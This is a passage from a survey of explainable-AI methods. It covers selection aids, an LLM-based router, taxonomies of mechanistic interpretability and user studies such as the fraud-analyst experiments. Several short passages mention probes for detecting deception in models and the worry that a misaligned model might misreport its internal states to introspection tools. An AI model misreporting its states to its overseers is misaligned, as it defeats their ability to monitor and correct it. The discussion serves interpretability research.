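The guide helps the developer more than the tree does, because it covers confidence under "Performance" and offers uncertainty estimates, which most taxonomies of explanation methods leave out. For an overview of the network, the guide lists seven methods but gives no advice on choosing among them.

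Partial dependence plots are one of the options for "What if", but Arya and colleagues classify them as global because they show a feature's effect across many applicants. The effect for this applicant may differ, so rerunning the network with the new income would be safer.

The Question Bank is also partly based on a taxonomy. Liao and colleagues began with Guidotti and colleagues' categories of methods, dropped distinctions that mattered mainly to data scientists, and worked out which questions the remaining kinds of method could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM and collected 170 user questions. The existing categories covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as too specific to one product, and the rest led to five new types of question, including questions about how the system changes over time. They describe their table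 of questions and methods as "perhaps over-simplified".

### The role of the person asking

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) starts with who needs the explanation. It distinguishes developers, operators (such as doctors and bankers who use a model's output at work), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (the people the decisions affect). A second table matches six groups of methods to these roles. The refused applicant is a subject, and the table recommends only counterfactuals for subjects. For developers it recommends four groups: gradient-based feature attribution, surrogate methods such as LIME and SHAP, and two that look inside a network, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders.

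The table gives the applicant a clear answer, but that answer doesn't follow from the categories alone. Dhar and colleagues write that local methods better serve operators and subjects, while global ones are more useful to developers and validators. Yet in their table they classify gradient-based attribution as local and recommend it to developers and validators. They also consider counterfactuals more intuitive and easier to act on, which is probably a better reason to give them to applicants than the fact that they are local.

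A person's role is also only a rough guide to what they want. An applicant who suspects the bank of treating her neighbourhood unfairly is a subject with a validator's goal. If the bank treats her as a validator, the table lists four groups of methods instead of one. Dhar and colleagues accept that one person can have several roles and say they don't intend the categories to be rigid.

Other researchers divide people differently. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) combines earlier lists into five audiences, including the system's owners, and says there is no absolute truth about how many there are. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) criticizes researchers for often developing frameworks of users' needs from theory without evaluating them directly, and its examples include a framework by Langer and colleagues (2021).

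### How many methods remain

These are the results for the two people, leaving out Speith's proposals:

| Aid | What someone has to supply | What remains for the applicant | What remains for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya and colleagues' tree | Answers to technical questions | CEM from the toolkit, or CEM, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals from the wider literature | ProfWeight for an overview, nothing for confidence |
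| Liao and colleagues' 2021 guide | The person's question | Five methods for "Why", three for "How to be that" | Seven methods for an overview, uncertainty estimates for confidence |
| Dhar and colleagues' table | The person's role | Counterfactuals | Four groups of methods |

All three aids include some kind of counterfactual or contrastive explanation for an applicant who wants a different decision next time. They place LIME and SHAP differently. The tree puts them on the same branch as counterfactuals, the guide lists them as answers to a different question, and Dhar and colleagues' table assigns them to developers and validators.

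The guide separates the methods better than the tree because "How to be that" describes what the applicant wants to achieve, whereas "local" and "post-hoc" describe the explanation. However, the number of methods left is a poor measure of success by itself. The toolkit's single answer reflects what IBM had implemented by 2019, and an aid that always returned SHAP would also leave only one method.

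None of the aids ranks the methods it leaves to choose from. CEM, DiCE and other counterfactual methods may recommend different changes to the same applicant, and she may be able to make only some of them.

### Leaving the choice to a language model

Vlases and Morrison want software to deal with the selection problem, in which someone picks a technique outside the adequate set, $E^*(\omega)$. People express their uncertainty in ordinary language, and most can't be expected to translate it reliably into a choice of technique.

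Their solution is a router. The user types a question, and a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in their example) works out what type of question it is and passes it to one of several programs, each of which runs one explanation technique. They suggest using question types like those in the Question Bank. Their example is for medical images and has four techniques. If $L$ is the set of everything a user might type and $E$ is the set of techniques, the router replaces the user's own mapping, $L \to E$, with

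$$f_{\text{sys}}: L \to E^*(\omega)$$

The notation hides a difficulty. The adequate set depends on the person's reason for asking, but the router sees only the words. An applicant who wants to reapply and one who suspects discrimination can both type "Why was I refused?". If no single technique would serve both of them, so that

$$E^*(\omega_1) \cap E^*(\omega_2) = \varnothing$$

then a router that picks one technique from those words alone will fail at least one applicant, however good the language model is. Vlases and Morrison recognise that a question may not fully express someone's uncertainty, and suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before choosing. That should help, although a bank employee could ask the same thing.

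The router also needs a correct list of which techniques answer which questions. If the list matches "What if I earned £5,000 more?" with a plot of averages, a language model could return the wrong explanation even if it interprets the question correctly.

Sometimes none of the available techniques may be adequate. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP and contrastive explanations. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. Choosing better among the same explanations might not have satisfied these experts, though the study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews.

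Vlases and Morrison present the router as a design example. They report no user tests and no figures for how often it picks an adequate technique.

### Tests of the aids

In the most detailed trial, at a large hospital, Liao and colleagues worked with a team designing a system to predict patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospital stays. The team asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know about the system, and collected 54 questions. All nine asked "Why" questions, and six asked how to reduce a patient's risk, which the Question Bank classes as "How to be that".

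For the "Why" questions, the guide listed LIME and SHAP among others. The team agreed to show which features mattered, but used a different feature-importance method because they could reuse code from an earlier project. The guide helped them choose a kind of explanation, but they seem to have picked the method for convenience, much as practitioners elsewhere do.

For the other question, the team picked CEM from the guide but had to adapt it. The first design was of little practical use because some of the changes it recommended were impossible, such as undoing a past emergency visit. One participant had asked for plausible and actionable suggestions, adding, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers then restricted CEM to features that people could change, and the team linked these to practical steps, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine.

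The hospital study also gives a reason to doubt that each type of question needs one type of method. Participants asked "Why" for several reasons, including understanding a patient better, deciding what to do next and judging whether a prediction was reliable. So the team checked the whole design against a list of these needs instead of checking each answer separately.

The trial shows that a product team can use the guide, at least when the team includes several researchers in explainable AI. A second project, on crime analysis, had completed only the first half of the process. Neither project had a comparison team working without the guide.

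Sipos and colleagues tested whether the Question Bank covers what users want to know. They recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud for about 25 minutes each while using an AI tool to search museum images. Three researchers then independently matched the art historians' remarks to the bank's 49 questions and discussed their differences until they agreed.

The researchers coding the transcripts found some of the questions hard to tell apart, which is the difficulty that Vlases and Morrison cite. For example, they often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?". But both questions are in the "How" category, so confusing them wouldn't change which methods the guide offers. Users choosing an explanation might well find the task harder, but users didn't attempt it in this study.

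The art historians also had needs that the bank didn't cover, so Sipos and colleagues added 11 questions. Several were about what a button does, where a picture came from or who made the system. Documentation or a better interface could answer these, but LIME and SHAP could not. The study had only 12 participants, all from one profession, so it can't show how common such questions are elsewhere.

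None of these studies compares people who chose a method with an aid to people who chose without one. Arya and colleagues report no user test of their tree, and Dhar and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imagined case. Vlases and Morrison suggest comparing their router with an interface that only presents the techniques. To do that, researchers would need to know which techniques were adequate for each participant. The definition of $E^*(\omega)$ doesn't include a way to find out, so they would have to give people the explanations and measure which ones helped.

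## How does mechanistic interpretability classify its methods?

Developers who follow Dhar and colleagues' table may have to choose between circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders, both methods from mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field have their own taxonomies, which use different axes from the older surveys. They also disagree about which methods belong to the field.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

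In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish two technical and two cultural meanings of "mechanistic". The narrow technical meaning covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad one covers any research that describes a network's internals. The narrow cultural meaning covers research from a particular community, and the broad one covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

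A probe trained on the bank's letters reads the language model's activations without changing them, so it is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. LIME doesn't examine the network's internals, so it is mechanistic in neither technical sense. Whether the probe counts as mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who trained it.

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must trace the whole causal path from input to output. Most early work in the field would fail this test. For example, researchers found *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help to repeat whatever followed it. These heads explain how a model can continue "ABABA" with "B". But a full causal explanation would also have to show how the model recognises the repeating pattern and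 turns what the heads find into a prediction.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020. He wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which dominated interpretability research on image classifiers and were attracting criticism such as Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks. Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, but in 2021 the group around Olah turned to language models, where other researchers had been using probes, studying single neurons and running causal tests for years.

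The newcomers mostly came from outside language processing, and many worried that AI could pose an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums, in chat groups and at invite-only workshops, so many established researchers didn't know about it. Popular tutorials for newcomers often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. When the two communities met at academic conferences, some established researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were "reinventing" or "rediscovering" existing tools.

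Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example of how hard it became to distinguish mechanistic from non-mechanistic work by technique. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, classified activation patching as mechanistic. He credited the technique to the paper that introduced ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, but classified ROME itself as non-mechanistic, even though it relies on activation patching.

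Since then, many of the established researchers have adopted the label too, partly because it attracts students and funding. Readers can therefore infer little from the label about what a method does. It is also unreliable for finding papers. While researching *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science and found 23 publications from 2024 for "mechanistic interpretability" and 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". The first search missed relevant work that didn't use the term or had appeared only on blogs. In PubMed, a medical database, most of the results were about mechanisms in medicine.

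### What the schemes sort by

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) review over 300 works and use the term "inner interpretability" instead. They sort methods first by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations (the patterns of activation in a layer). They then sort them by whether they work during or after training. They chose this order because they think how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to engineers than when someone applies it.

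This order separates some similar methods. Researchers can train a network on a series of tasks by making individual weights specialise in particular tasks or by adding new neurons for each task. Räuker and colleagues consider these approaches conceptually similar, but their scheme puts the first under weights and the second under neurons.

On the other hand, these categories can link each part of a network to specific practical hazards, which few of the older categories do. Neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to apologies in the bank's letters might also respond to postcodes, and a developer who had looked only at the apologies would misunderstand it. Other neurons are "frivolous", meaning that the network works just as well without them. A developer who plans to explain single neurons can expect both problems, whichever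 method they use.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify methods along three axes: the scope of the analysis (from one neuron to a whole circuit), the task, and whether the researcher observes the network or intervenes in it. Probing counts as observation because the probe doesn't interact with the network, while activation patching counts as intervention. But their definition of intervention also includes altering the network's inputs, which LIME and occlusion do, so this last axis doesn't separate mechanistic methods from older ones.

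The history of attention maps shows why the difference matters. An attention head is a component of a language model that controls how much each word draws on the others, and researchers can plot its weights as a map. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how early studies treated these maps as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Michel and colleagues (2019) switched heads off one at a time and found that some with high weights hardly mattered and some that had looked minor were critical.

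Interventions can mislead too. Suppose two heads pass on the information that a letter admits a missed payment. If a researcher switches off only one, the other compensates and the draft reply stays the same, so each head looks unimportant. The researcher would have to switch off both to see their effect. The observation/intervention axis sorts methods by the kind of evidence they produce, but researchers can still draw wrong conclusions from causal evidence.

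*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) groups unsolved problems into those with the field's methods, those with applying them, and those with the field's place in society. It divides the methods by where a researcher starts. In *reverse engineering*, the researcher breaks the network into components, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then works out what each one does. In *concept-based interpretability*, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for components that match it, for example with a probe.

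This axis would help the bank's developers. If they suspect that the language model infers applicants' ethnicity, they can train a probe to detect it, but without a specific suspicion they have no labels to train on and need reverse engineering. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks may use concepts nobody would think to look for. A small model trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) turned out to use Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

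But researchers disagree about whether the second approach belongs to the field. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability partly by causal explanations that cover the process end to end, and uses this definition to distinguish the field from concept-based interpretability. The definition therefore excludes probes, which Sharkey and colleagues include.

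### Methods and orientations

The most recent of these surveys, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers methods up to the middle of 2026. Its authors include Saphra and other researchers from the older language-processing community. It distinguishes mechanistic methods from behavioural tests, input attribution (such as SHAP) and concept-based methods.

Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A plain probe meets only the first requirement. The analysis becomes mechanistic if a researcher uses the direction that the probe found to change the model's behaviour, so the term describes an experiment better than a tool.

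The survey applies the second requirement inconsistently. A plain sparse autoencoder only describes activations, as a probe does, and Saphra and Wiegreffe treat it as an unsupervised probe with the same lack of causal grounding. Yet Barez and colleagues list sparse autoencoders as a mechanistic method and probes as a concept-based one, though they warn that many of the features sparse autoencoders extract may play no causal role.

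The survey's chapters cover extracting features, finding circuits, reading intermediate representations, comparing and steering representations, tracking how networks learn, and tracing behaviour to training data. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the last meets neither requirement. They include it because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis, for instance to test a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from.

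They also separate methods from *orientations*. A method is an established procedure that people can use for different purposes, while an orientation is a research programme with its own goals, assumptions and trade-offs. They describe six:

| Orientation | Goal | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Do the work most likely to make powerful future models safe, using proxy tasks that researchers can measure today | Researchers can have a large impact without fully understanding a model |
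| Ambitious | Understand completely how a model computes its outputs | Partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures |
| Developmental | Explain how representations and abilities form during training | Properties that are hard to study in a finished model leave measurable signs as it learns |
| Across time | Predict what training will produce, and change it early | Researchers can learn enough about training to forecast problems and prevent them |
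| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | A model may have access to information about itself that outsiders can't easily recover |
| Automated | Analyse large models with little human labour | Manual analysis is the bottleneck |

Researchers with different orientations can use the same method. A pragmatic researcher might use a probe to detect deception without investigating how the deception works. A researcher who studies how models change during training might run the same probe on copies of the model saved along the way, to see when signs of deception first appear.

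Barez and colleagues point out that the orientations overlap. Someone who uses a simple probe as an early warning during training fits both the pragmatic and the across-time orientations. The orientations overlap because the list combines several axes, as do the mixed taxonomies that Speith criticised. Pragmatic and ambitious researchers disagree about how much understanding is necessary. The developmental and across-time orientations are defined by studying the training process, and the introspective and automated ones by who or what produces the explanation.

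Some of the work in these orientations doesn't involve explanation methods. Work across time includes filtering training data so that a model never learns something dangerous. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, language models trained on filtered data stayed resistant even after 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats. Filtering may well make a model safer, but it doesn't explain the model. Pragmatic researchers will use whatever works, including prompting, which doesn't examine the model's internals and so doesn't meet the survey's first requirement for mechanistic analysis.

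### Four tools on the old and new axes

Classifying the same four tools under every scheme makes the schemes easier to compare. The first three tools below, the probe, the sparse autoencoder and activation patching, are familiar. The fourth is an *activation verbaliser*, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Given the activations from one of the bank's letters, it might output "The writer has recently lost a job."

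Not every survey covers all four, so some of the entries apply a survey's definitions to a tool that it doesn't classify.

| Axis | Probe | Sparse autoencoder | Activation patching | Activation verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ante-hoc or post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Model-agnostic or model-specific | Model-specific | Model-specific | Model-specific | Model-specific |
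| Local or global | Global, but can read a single input | Global dictionary, local list of active features | Local for one pair of inputs, broader over many pairs | Local |
| Output format | A label and an accuracy figure | Active features that someone has to name | A change in the model's output | Text |
| Part of the network (Räuker and colleagues) | Representations | Representations | Any part the researcher replaces | Representations |
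| Task (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | Locating features | Disentangling features | Finding circuits | None listed, but closest to locating features |
| Observation or intervention (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | Observation | Observation | Intervention | Observation |
| Starting point (Sharkey and colleagues) | A concept | Components | A component | Depends on the question |
| Family (Barez and colleagues) | Concept-based | Mechanistic | Mechanistic | Mechanistic |

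Two of the three axes that older taxonomies share don't separate these four tools. All four are post-hoc and model-specific, as are integrated gradients and TCAV. A bank that sees only a vendor's scores can rule them all out because they are model-specific, but that label doesn't help a bank with access to the model's internals choose among them. The label is also slightly misleading. Räuker and colleagues note that people can run a probe on any internal representation from any model, so these tools require access to internals rather than a particular kind of model.

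The ante-hoc/post-hoc axis becomes useful again when less popular methods are included. Räuker and colleagues describe 18 families of methods, of which seven apply during training, ten apply afterwards and one can do either. The first group includes training a network with few connections so that its circuits are easier to follow. Barez and colleagues' survey also covers newer methods that apply during training. A developer who has to explain a finished model can use only methods that apply after training, unlike a laboratory that trains its own models.

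The local/global axis separates the tools only loosely, because the same tool can be local or global depending on how someone uses it. One run of activation patching concerns two particular letters, but a researcher who averages the results over a thousand such pairs is making a claim about the model's general behaviour.

Output format works better than either, although it is one of the older properties. Each of the four tools returns a different kind of output, which affects how much work remains. Someone still has to name the features of a sparse autoencoder, whereas anyone can read a sentence from a verbaliser, although a readable sentence is not necessarily faithful.

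Among the newer axes, classifying by part of the network puts three of the four tools in the same place, and classifying by observation versus intervention only separates patching from the rest. Sharkey and colleagues classify by starting point, which separates the probe from the sparse autoencoder, as the other two axes can't. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's task axis gives each of the three established tools a separate entry. It also comes closest to classifying tools by purpose, though "finding circuits" is a research task and the bank would still have to decide why it wanted a circuit.

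The verbaliser is the hardest to place. In their discussion of introspective interpretability, Barez and colleagues say that verbalisers generally don't count as introspective, because the explainer is technically a separate model. But their comparison of the six orientations lists activation verbalisers among the main introspective tools. Many verbalisers start out as copies of the model they explain, so it isn't obvious whether the model is explaining itself. The answer affects how far to trust the output. Barez and colleagues rate introspective work low for robustness to deception, and warn that a misaligned model might misreport its own states. A separately trained explainer may not have the same incentive to misreport them.

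### Is it a separate field?

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc, model-specific approach within explainable AI. Kadem and Zheng instead treat it as a third category, separate from post-hoc explanation and from models that are interpretable by design. They put attention maps under post-hoc explanation and switching off attention heads under mechanistic interpretability. But they say the categories can overlap, and that plotting attention can also be part of a mechanistic analysis.

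Kowalska and Kwaśnicka have the stronger argument about methods. Tracing circuits in a trained network is post-hoc explanation by the usual definition, and much of the field could be called model-specific interpretability without changing the older taxonomies. Some of the calculations are also the same. Räuker and colleagues describe researchers computing Shapley values for neurons, as SHAP does for the entries on a loan form. Researchers have also returned to gradient-based attribution to study components inside a network, although Olah coined the field's name to distance it from saliency maps.

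Critics add that the newer methods repeat known failures. Researchers who used probes on language models learned years ago that they needed proper baselines, because some probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the linear probes and sparse autoencoders now popular in mechanistic interpretability are open to many of the old criticisms, including that they lack causal evidence. A harsher complaint is that the name "mechanistic interpretability" distanced this research from saliency maps just as those maps were failing tests, and that the new methods then failed in similar ways.

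The complaints about reinvention come largely from social media posts, but Saphra and Wiegreffe provide stronger evidence by tracing the shared methods and problems through published papers. They also credit mechanistic interpretability with studying how pairs of attention heads work together, whereas earlier work had described heads one at a time. They add that it more often uses causal methods to validate claims about attention.

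In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) make the best case that mechanistic interpretability really differs from the rest of explainable AI. They describe most explainable AI as a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop many methods, identify situations that call for an explanation, and match one to the other. This strategy can tell an applicant which income would have changed a decision. But they argue that it can't show how the whole system works, even if someone puts the results of many methods side by side. Mechanistic interpretability aims for a *holistic* explanation of how a network's parts work together to produce its behaviour.

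An explanation can be global without being holistic. For example, a partial dependence plot of the bank's scores against income is global, but it gives no information about the parts of the network that produce those scores.

They give the example of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

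Their main case study is the work of Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, and grouped the neurons into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections backwards from neurons that seemed to detect curves, and found that simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. To check whether the neurons were responding only to particular curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. One of the researchers also built a similar circuit by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but what it does can be described in a few sentences.

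Kästner and Crook stress that the way the researchers worked, rather than any individual method, makes this work distinctive. The researchers coordinated several methods, formed hypotheses and kept testing them, as biologists do when they study an organism. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, similarly argues for breaking a network into parts, locating their functions and putting the parts back together, and says this can uncover elements that older techniques may miss.

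Kästner and Crook argue that researchers can understand large models without examining every parameter, because the same patterns recur throughout a network. They also argue that artificial networks are easier to study than brains, which biologists still don't fully understand, because researchers can read every weight and run any experiment they like. These are reasonable grounds for trying to explain large models mechanistically, but the paper's main example covers curve detection in the first five layers of one image classifier. Two years later, Barez and colleagues report that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and scale poorly, and that the ambitious orientation's results still come mainly from small, controlled settings.

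The two sides are also closer than the talk of separate fields suggests. Kästner and Crook call mechanistic interpretability a distinctive approach *to* explainable AI, consider the two strategies complementary, and accept that the extra effort may be justified only when the stakes are high. Their claim is about how researchers work, which a taxonomy of methods can't capture, because either kind of project can use the same probe.

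Kästner and Crook's standard would also exclude some research that is now called mechanistic interpretability. For example, a pragmatic researcher might find a direction in a model's activations, use it to fix one problem and stop there. That researcher has matched a method to a situation, which is what Kästner and Crook mean by divide and conquer.

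## Does testing methods against a goal work better?

With most taxonomies, people have to infer from a method's properties whether it will work in their situation. *Goal-driven evaluation* measures this directly. You specify who will use the explanation, what decision they have to make and how success will be measured, then compare how well people do with each method and with no explanation.

Suppose the bank's loan officers decide borderline applications by hand. The bank could show some officers only the application, others the application and the network's score, and others both of these plus an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual method. It would then compare how much money each group's decisions lost and how long they took. Without the group that sees the score but no explanation, the bank might credit an explanation with an improvement that came from the score.

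### What to test, and on whom

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a *human-grounded* evaluation, people, often non-experts, do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting what a model will output. A *functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal property of the explanation, such as its length, as a stand-in for quality, and involves no people. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence but costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim think formal measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

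In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) gives a philosophical argument for starting with the goal. An explanation method is a means, and people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers their end. Specifying the end means stating what to explain, to whom, and why, because one person may have several questions that call for different methods.

Buchholz sorts four methods by what they explain and to whom, and calls the resulting table a starting point for a taxonomy. Its entries reflect what the methods' inventors intended. For example, Buchholz lists LIME as a means for people who operate a system or act on its outputs, because Ribeiro and colleagues offered it to users. The account leaves open whether LIME helps them, which is an empirical question. Buchholz also accepts that several methods will usually suit even a very specific goal. The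 account is therefore most useful for deciding what to test.

Many researchers instead assess explanations against a list of desirable properties. The best-known list is in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that a third offered only hand-picked examples as evidence. The list has twelve properties. Six concern an explanation's content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity. Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation, while context, coherence and controllability concern the user. One advantage over hand-picked examples is that the list separates correctness (faithfulness to the model) from coherence (agreement with what people already believe). Researchers often confuse the two when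 they judge an explanation by whether it looks reasonable.

However, the twelve properties can easily become twelve more axes. *EXCODER* (2026), which explains time series classifiers, uses several of them as a checklist of automatic measures. It assesses coherence by whether different explanation methods agree, which doesn't require asking users. Some properties, such as completeness and compactness, also conflict, so the bank can't use the scores until it has decided what the explanation is for.

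### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two experiments on payment fraud show how much a test's design can matter. For *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with an online retailer whose model automatically approves safe orders and rejects risky ones. Professional analysts review the uncertain orders.

Three analysts reviewed 1,300 of these orders, half of them fraudulent. They saw only the order details for 200 orders, and the details and the model's score for another 200. For the remaining 900, they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for tree-based models), with 300 orders for each. All explanations listed six features in the same layout, so that the analysts would judge the content and not the design.

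The analysts were right 62% of the time when they saw only the order. With the score as well, they were faster but right only 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With explanations, their accuracy was between 57% and 60%. The explanations seemed to undo some of the harm from the score, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant.

The analysts decided significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME or SHAP. They liked LIME least, probably because its explanations were repetitive. It used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations.

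In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer, analysts and methods, but made it more like the analysts' everyday work. They used the real fraud rate among reviewed orders (15%), let the analysts pass suspicious orders to a senior colleague, as they can in their job, and increased the number of orders to 500 per condition. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in an order's timestamp.

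The other major change was the measure of success. Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but the retailer doesn't. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that each legitimate customer would later bring in three times the value of the current order. They also assumed that a customer whose order was blocked had a 50% chance of not completing the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, which makes the expected loss 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. They set the cost of approving a fraudulent order at three times its value. With these figures, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses is

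$$\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}} + 3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

where $V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the total value of legitimate orders that analysts rejected, $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the value of fraudulent orders they approved, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ is the value of all legitimate orders.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 |
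|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Order and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the later experiment the score made analysts more accurate, so the explanations had no loss of accuracy to reverse. None of the three methods significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost compared with the score alone, and none did better than the placebos. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The 2021 results might have led a retailer to add SHAP to its score, but the 2022 results favour showing the score alone.

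The fraud rate probably explains part of the difference. Analysts who expect most orders to be legitimate will approve most of them, which is costly when half are fraudulent. But Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, and the analysts had already taken part in one experiment, so it is impossible to say how much each change mattered. Amarasinghe and colleagues also overstate the contrast by saying the earlier study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

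How well the analysts did also depends on the measure. At a fraud rate of 15%, someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, that person would lose about 13% of possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

The analysts' opinions would have been a poor guide to choosing a method. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME. But revenue loss was highest with LIME, although the difference wasn't significant. The analysts noticed that the placebos were poor and felt less confident when they saw them, but this didn't affect their performance.

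### Looking for a fault nobody has mentioned

Developers often use explanations to check whether a model relies on a *spurious signal*, something that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as the word "Posting" in LIME's newsgroup example. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find such signals without being told what to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on spurious signals, for instance by adding a hospital's tag to all the X-rays in one age group.

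They then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend using a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some saw explanations from SmoothGrad, some saw explanations from TCAV, and some saw the training examples that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible spurious signals.

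Participants who hadn't received a warning didn't clearly reject the faulty classifier with any of the methods. Their median rating was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one, so the explanations may have made them a little more cautious. Among those who had received a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

The three methods belong to different categories in most taxonomies, and all three failed when people didn't know what to look for. TCAV's success when people did know makes sense, because a developer has to name a concept before TCAV can test for it. A developer with no particular suspicion has little reason to expect any of the three to help much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure the same ability and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown signals, so the question isn't settled.

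### Predicting what a model will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people learn how a model behaves. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from the 723 who passed screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions, and most also saw an explanation for each. They then had to predict the model's output for seven new pictures without explanations, so an explanation could help only if it had taught them something that also applied to new pictures.

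A method's *utility* is how often people predict the model correctly after studying its explanations, divided by how often they do so after studying the same pictures without explanations:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction, explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction, no explanations})}$$

The researchers used three tasks, each with a different model. The first model told wolves from huskies but relied on the background, the second classified leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third often confused two species of fox. The table shows each method's utility averaged over the rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.

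| Method | Type | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
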